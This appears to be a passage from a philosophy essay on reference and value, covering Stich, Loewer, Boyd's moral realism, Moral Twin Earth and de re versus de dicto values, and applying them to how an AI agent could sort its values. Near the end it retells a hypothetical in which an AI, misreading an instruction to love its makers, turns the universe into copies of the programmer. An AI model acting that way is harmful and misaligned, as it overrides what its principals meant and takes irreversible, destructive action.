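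Suppose she believes that Thales drank water. The belief is a state of her brain, and it is true or false only because some mapping connects its parts to things in the world. Our usual mapping follows causal chains and connects "water" to H₂O, so the belief is true if Thales drank H₂O. Another mapping connects "water" to H₂O or XYZ, and the belief is what Stich calls TRUE* if Thales drank either. There are countless such mappings, and Stich thinks we use ours by cultural and historical accident. The description rule and the causal rule correspond to two of them. Miščević (1991) contrasts a scheme on which "Jonah" refers to the man at the origin of the name with one on which it refers to whoever best fits the stories.

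Gilbert Harman objected that the same argument would show that people shouldn't care whether their desires come true. He didn't work out the details, but Oscar can serve as an example. Oscar's desire for water comes true if he gets H₂O, and it comes TRUE* if he gets H₂O or XYZ. By the same argument, if the choice between the mappings is an accident, he has no reason to prefer that his desire come true rather than TRUE*.

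Stich (1991) replies to critics in *Evaluating Cognitive Strategies* that the two cases differ. The genie changes people's minds, not the world, so the matching offer would be to change someone's desires until the world satisfies more of them, and hardly anyone wants that. This may protect Stich's argument about belief, but it doesn't help the causal rule. An agent in an ontological crisis has to change its own mind by choosing a mapping from its old values to its new world-model, and it wants a reason to choose the causal one.

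In *The Value of Truth* (1993), Barry Loewer defends true belief on the grounds that it is useful. He uses decision theory to show that a free and relevant test never lowers the expected value of a choice, and that more accurate tests are generally worth more. As an invented example, suppose a well is 70 per cent likely to be safe, and Oscar values a safe drink at +10, a poisonous one at −20 and no drink at 0.

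| What Oscar can do before choosing | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Choose at once | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 |
| Use a test that is right 90 per cent of the time | 0.63 × 10 − 0.03 × 20 = 5.7 |
| Use a perfect test | 0.7 × 10 = 7 |

He should want accurate beliefs about the well, but the calculation takes his values as given, since it begins with +10 for a safe drink. A test that can't tell H₂O from XYZ is good enough if he only wants to quench his thirst, but not if he wants H₂O for its own sake. So what he values determines which mapping is useful to him, whereas the causal rule needed the mapping to determine what he values.

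Loewer also points out that anyone who believes something is committed to believing that it is true, so nobody can knowingly set out to have beliefs that are merely TRUE*. Similarly, while Oscar wants water, he will see an offer of "water or something like it" as a change of subject. Harman's notion of truth suits this reply because it applies only to thoughts that people can state in their own concepts. But Stich answers that such a notion doesn't cover thoughts that require concepts they don't yet have. A schoolboy who cared only about that kind of truth would refuse to learn chemistry, since none of his new beliefs would count as true. The diamond maker has the same problem, because its old concepts don't apply to the new model just when it needs them to.

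However, Stich's argument establishes less than it seems to. A preference isn't worthless just because it arose by accident, or Marta would have to give up Daniel, whom she met by accident. Stich does show that nobody has a reason to care about the causal mapping for its own sake. When the mapping leads to something a person cares about, as it leads Marta to Daniel, her reason is that she already cares about that thing.

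### "Good" on two planets

Richard Boyd's *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988) would give the causal rule a much larger role, because it applies a causal theory of reference to the word "good". For Boyd, a word refers to a kind when the causes that shape its use tend, over time, to make what people say with it more nearly true of that kind. He thinks "good" refers in this way to a cluster of things that meet important human needs, such as health, friendship and control over one's own life, together with whatever makes them tend to support one another. On this view, people can be badly wrong about goodness and still be talking about it, just as people were once wrong about water.

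In the early 1990s Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons replied with a new version of Putnam's thought experiment. Moral Twin Earth is very like Earth, and its people also use "good" and "right" to judge actions and to decide what to do. Suppose that the consequences of actions regulate how people on Earth use these words, while rules that forbid certain actions whatever the consequences regulate how people on Moral Twin Earth use them. Perhaps this is because people on Moral Twin Earth feel guilt more readily and sympathy less readily.

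A visitor from Earth says it would be right to break a promise to one person in order to help five, and her host says it would be wrong. On Boyd's theory their words refer to different properties, so both claims can be true and the two don't disagree. That result is correct for Oscar and his double, who have nothing to argue about once they know the chemistry, but it seems wrong here because the visitor and her host would go on arguing about what to do. Horgan and Timmons conclude that causal regulation doesn't fix what moral words mean.

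Defenders of views like Boyd's have several answers. David Copp suggests that the two words may differ in meaning but be close enough for each to be the best translation of the other. Janice Dowell doubts that competence in English gives anyone insight into what words mean on a hypothetical planet. David Plunkett and Tim Sundell argue that people who mean different things by a word can still disagree, since they may be disputing how it should be used.

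Any of these answers might rescue the theory of reference, but none would help the visitor decide what to do about the promise. Even if she learns which causes regulate her use of "right", she can still ask whether her host has the better standard. Knowing the causes won't settle that question, because they explain his use as fully as hers.

The difficulty also arises on Earth. Sofia learned the word "just" in a town where the judges nearly always found for the landowners, and her teachers praised their rulings as models of justice. The landowners' advantage was a proxy in her education, as the metal letter was in the detector's. If her concept followed the pattern in its examples, she would have to conclude that justice favours landowners. Boyd could reply that complaints and reforms also shape the use of "just" and correct it in the long run. But even if the landowners had silenced every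 complaint, Sofia would still have been right to call the court unjust.

### This very thing, or whatever fits

Philosophers call an attitude de re ("about the thing") if it concerns a particular thing however one describes it, and de dicto ("about what is said") if it concerns whatever fits a description. Someone who wants to see her brother has a de re wish. Someone who wants to thank whoever found her wallet has a de dicto wish, which would have concerned a different person if someone else had found it.

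*Madagascar revisited* distinguishes "Madagascar" from "Gödel" by speakers' de re beliefs. The sailors had such beliefs about the island, and these could shift the name's reference to it, whereas people who know Gödel only for the theorem have no de re beliefs about Schmidt.

Values divide in much the same way. A value that concerns a particular thing follows that thing when the description turns out to be false, and a value that concerns whatever fits drops the thing and keeps the description. Kraut's duplicate helps to tell them apart, and it is also useful to ask whether a thing would keep its value if it lost the features that first made someone prize it. Here are some of the things Sofia values:

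| What Sofia values | Would an exact duplicate do? | Would it keep its value without those features? | What her value follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her son Leo | No | Yes | Leo himself |
| Her grandfather's watch | No | Yes, even if it stopped | That watch, provided it was his |
| Clean water | Yes | No | Whatever is safe to drink |
| Justice | Yes, an equally fair ruling would do | No | A standard she may not yet understand fully |

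The causal rule best fits Sofia's love for Leo. Kreft (2022) notes in *Irreplaceability and the Desire-Account of Love* that people in love take the beloved to be irreplaceable, even by someone with better qualities. Sofia could be wrong about nearly everything Leo has done and still love him.

It suits the watch less well. Suppose her uncle lost the original on a train in 1985 and secretly replaced it with another of the same make. Sofia has wound the replacement every morning for twenty years, so it caused almost every episode in the history of her concept. If she learned the truth, she might keep it out of habit, but she would feel that she had lost her grandfather's watch long ago. She valued a particular object on condition that a certain story about it was true, which is most like the hybrid theory of reference. Grau and Pury found weak evidence of this kind of value. People thought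 it slightly less appropriate to feel the same about duplicate shoes if the originals had been a friend's gift, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

The causal rule can be dangerous when applied to clean water. From the 1970s, millions of people in Bangladesh drank from tube wells, which spared them the diseases they caught from pond water, and they called the well water clean. In the 1990s scientists found that much of it contained harmful amounts of arsenic. If "clean water" referred to whatever was in the wells where people learned the phrase, they would have had a reason to keep drinking it. But they wanted water that wouldn't make them ill, and that description correctly excludes the contaminated water.

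Justice is a harder case, because Sofia's description of it may be as faulty as her examples. She might define justice as following the law and later decide that a law was unjust. Yudkowsky's third reading fits here, since she treats her present idea as an approximation of something better. But that better thing doesn't have to be the town's court or anything else that caused her concept.

### How an agent could sort its values

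An agent can start by asking whether it values a thing only as a means. In Yudkowsky's design, an AI that grants requests because doing so leads to Friendliness records that link and stops granting them in cases where the link fails. Most people value clean water as a means, and someone who knows what the water is for can apply the description without asking what the words refer to. Such a record can't help with things valued for their own sake.

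For some valued objects, the agent can imagine replacements. An AI that skipped this step could go badly wrong. In one of Yudkowsky's dialogues, a programmer tells an AI to love its mother and father, meaning the people who made it, and the AI decides to turn the universe into copies of the programmer. It was meant to love particular people but loves a pattern instead, so it treats more copies as better.

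Exact duplicates can't settle every case, because a duplicate of a gold ring is also gold. As Putnam's remark about wedding rings suggests, we have to offer a couple a convincing imitation to find out whether they want gold or only its look. The diamond maker would similarly need to consider good glass. But its old world-model defined diamond by look and hardness, so the agent may have no settled response to a stone with the same look and hardness but a different chemistry.

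People can't always trust their predictions of how they would respond to a duplicate. Grau and Pury asked people how likely they were to feel the same about a duplicate and how appropriate that would be. For loved ones, pets and shoes, people expected to accept the duplicate less readily than they thought appropriate. For acquaintances it was the other way round, and they suspected that they would accept a new waiter more easily than they should. People may therefore classify a value differently depending on whether they ask what they would do or what they would approve of.

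When the agent's own responses don't settle the question, it can ask the people who gave it the value. In a later version of the dialogue about parents, the AI decides that a ten-second check is a small delay compared with a mistake it can't undo, so it asks and learns that the programmer didn't want any copies. The diamond maker could also ask its engineers. Any material as hard and tough as diamond will do if they wanted it for drill tips, but if they wanted it for engagement rings, glass won't do, however good it looks, and perhaps a laboratory stone won't either. The engineers may disagree, or never have thought about it, even though they all learned the word "diamond" from the same stones.
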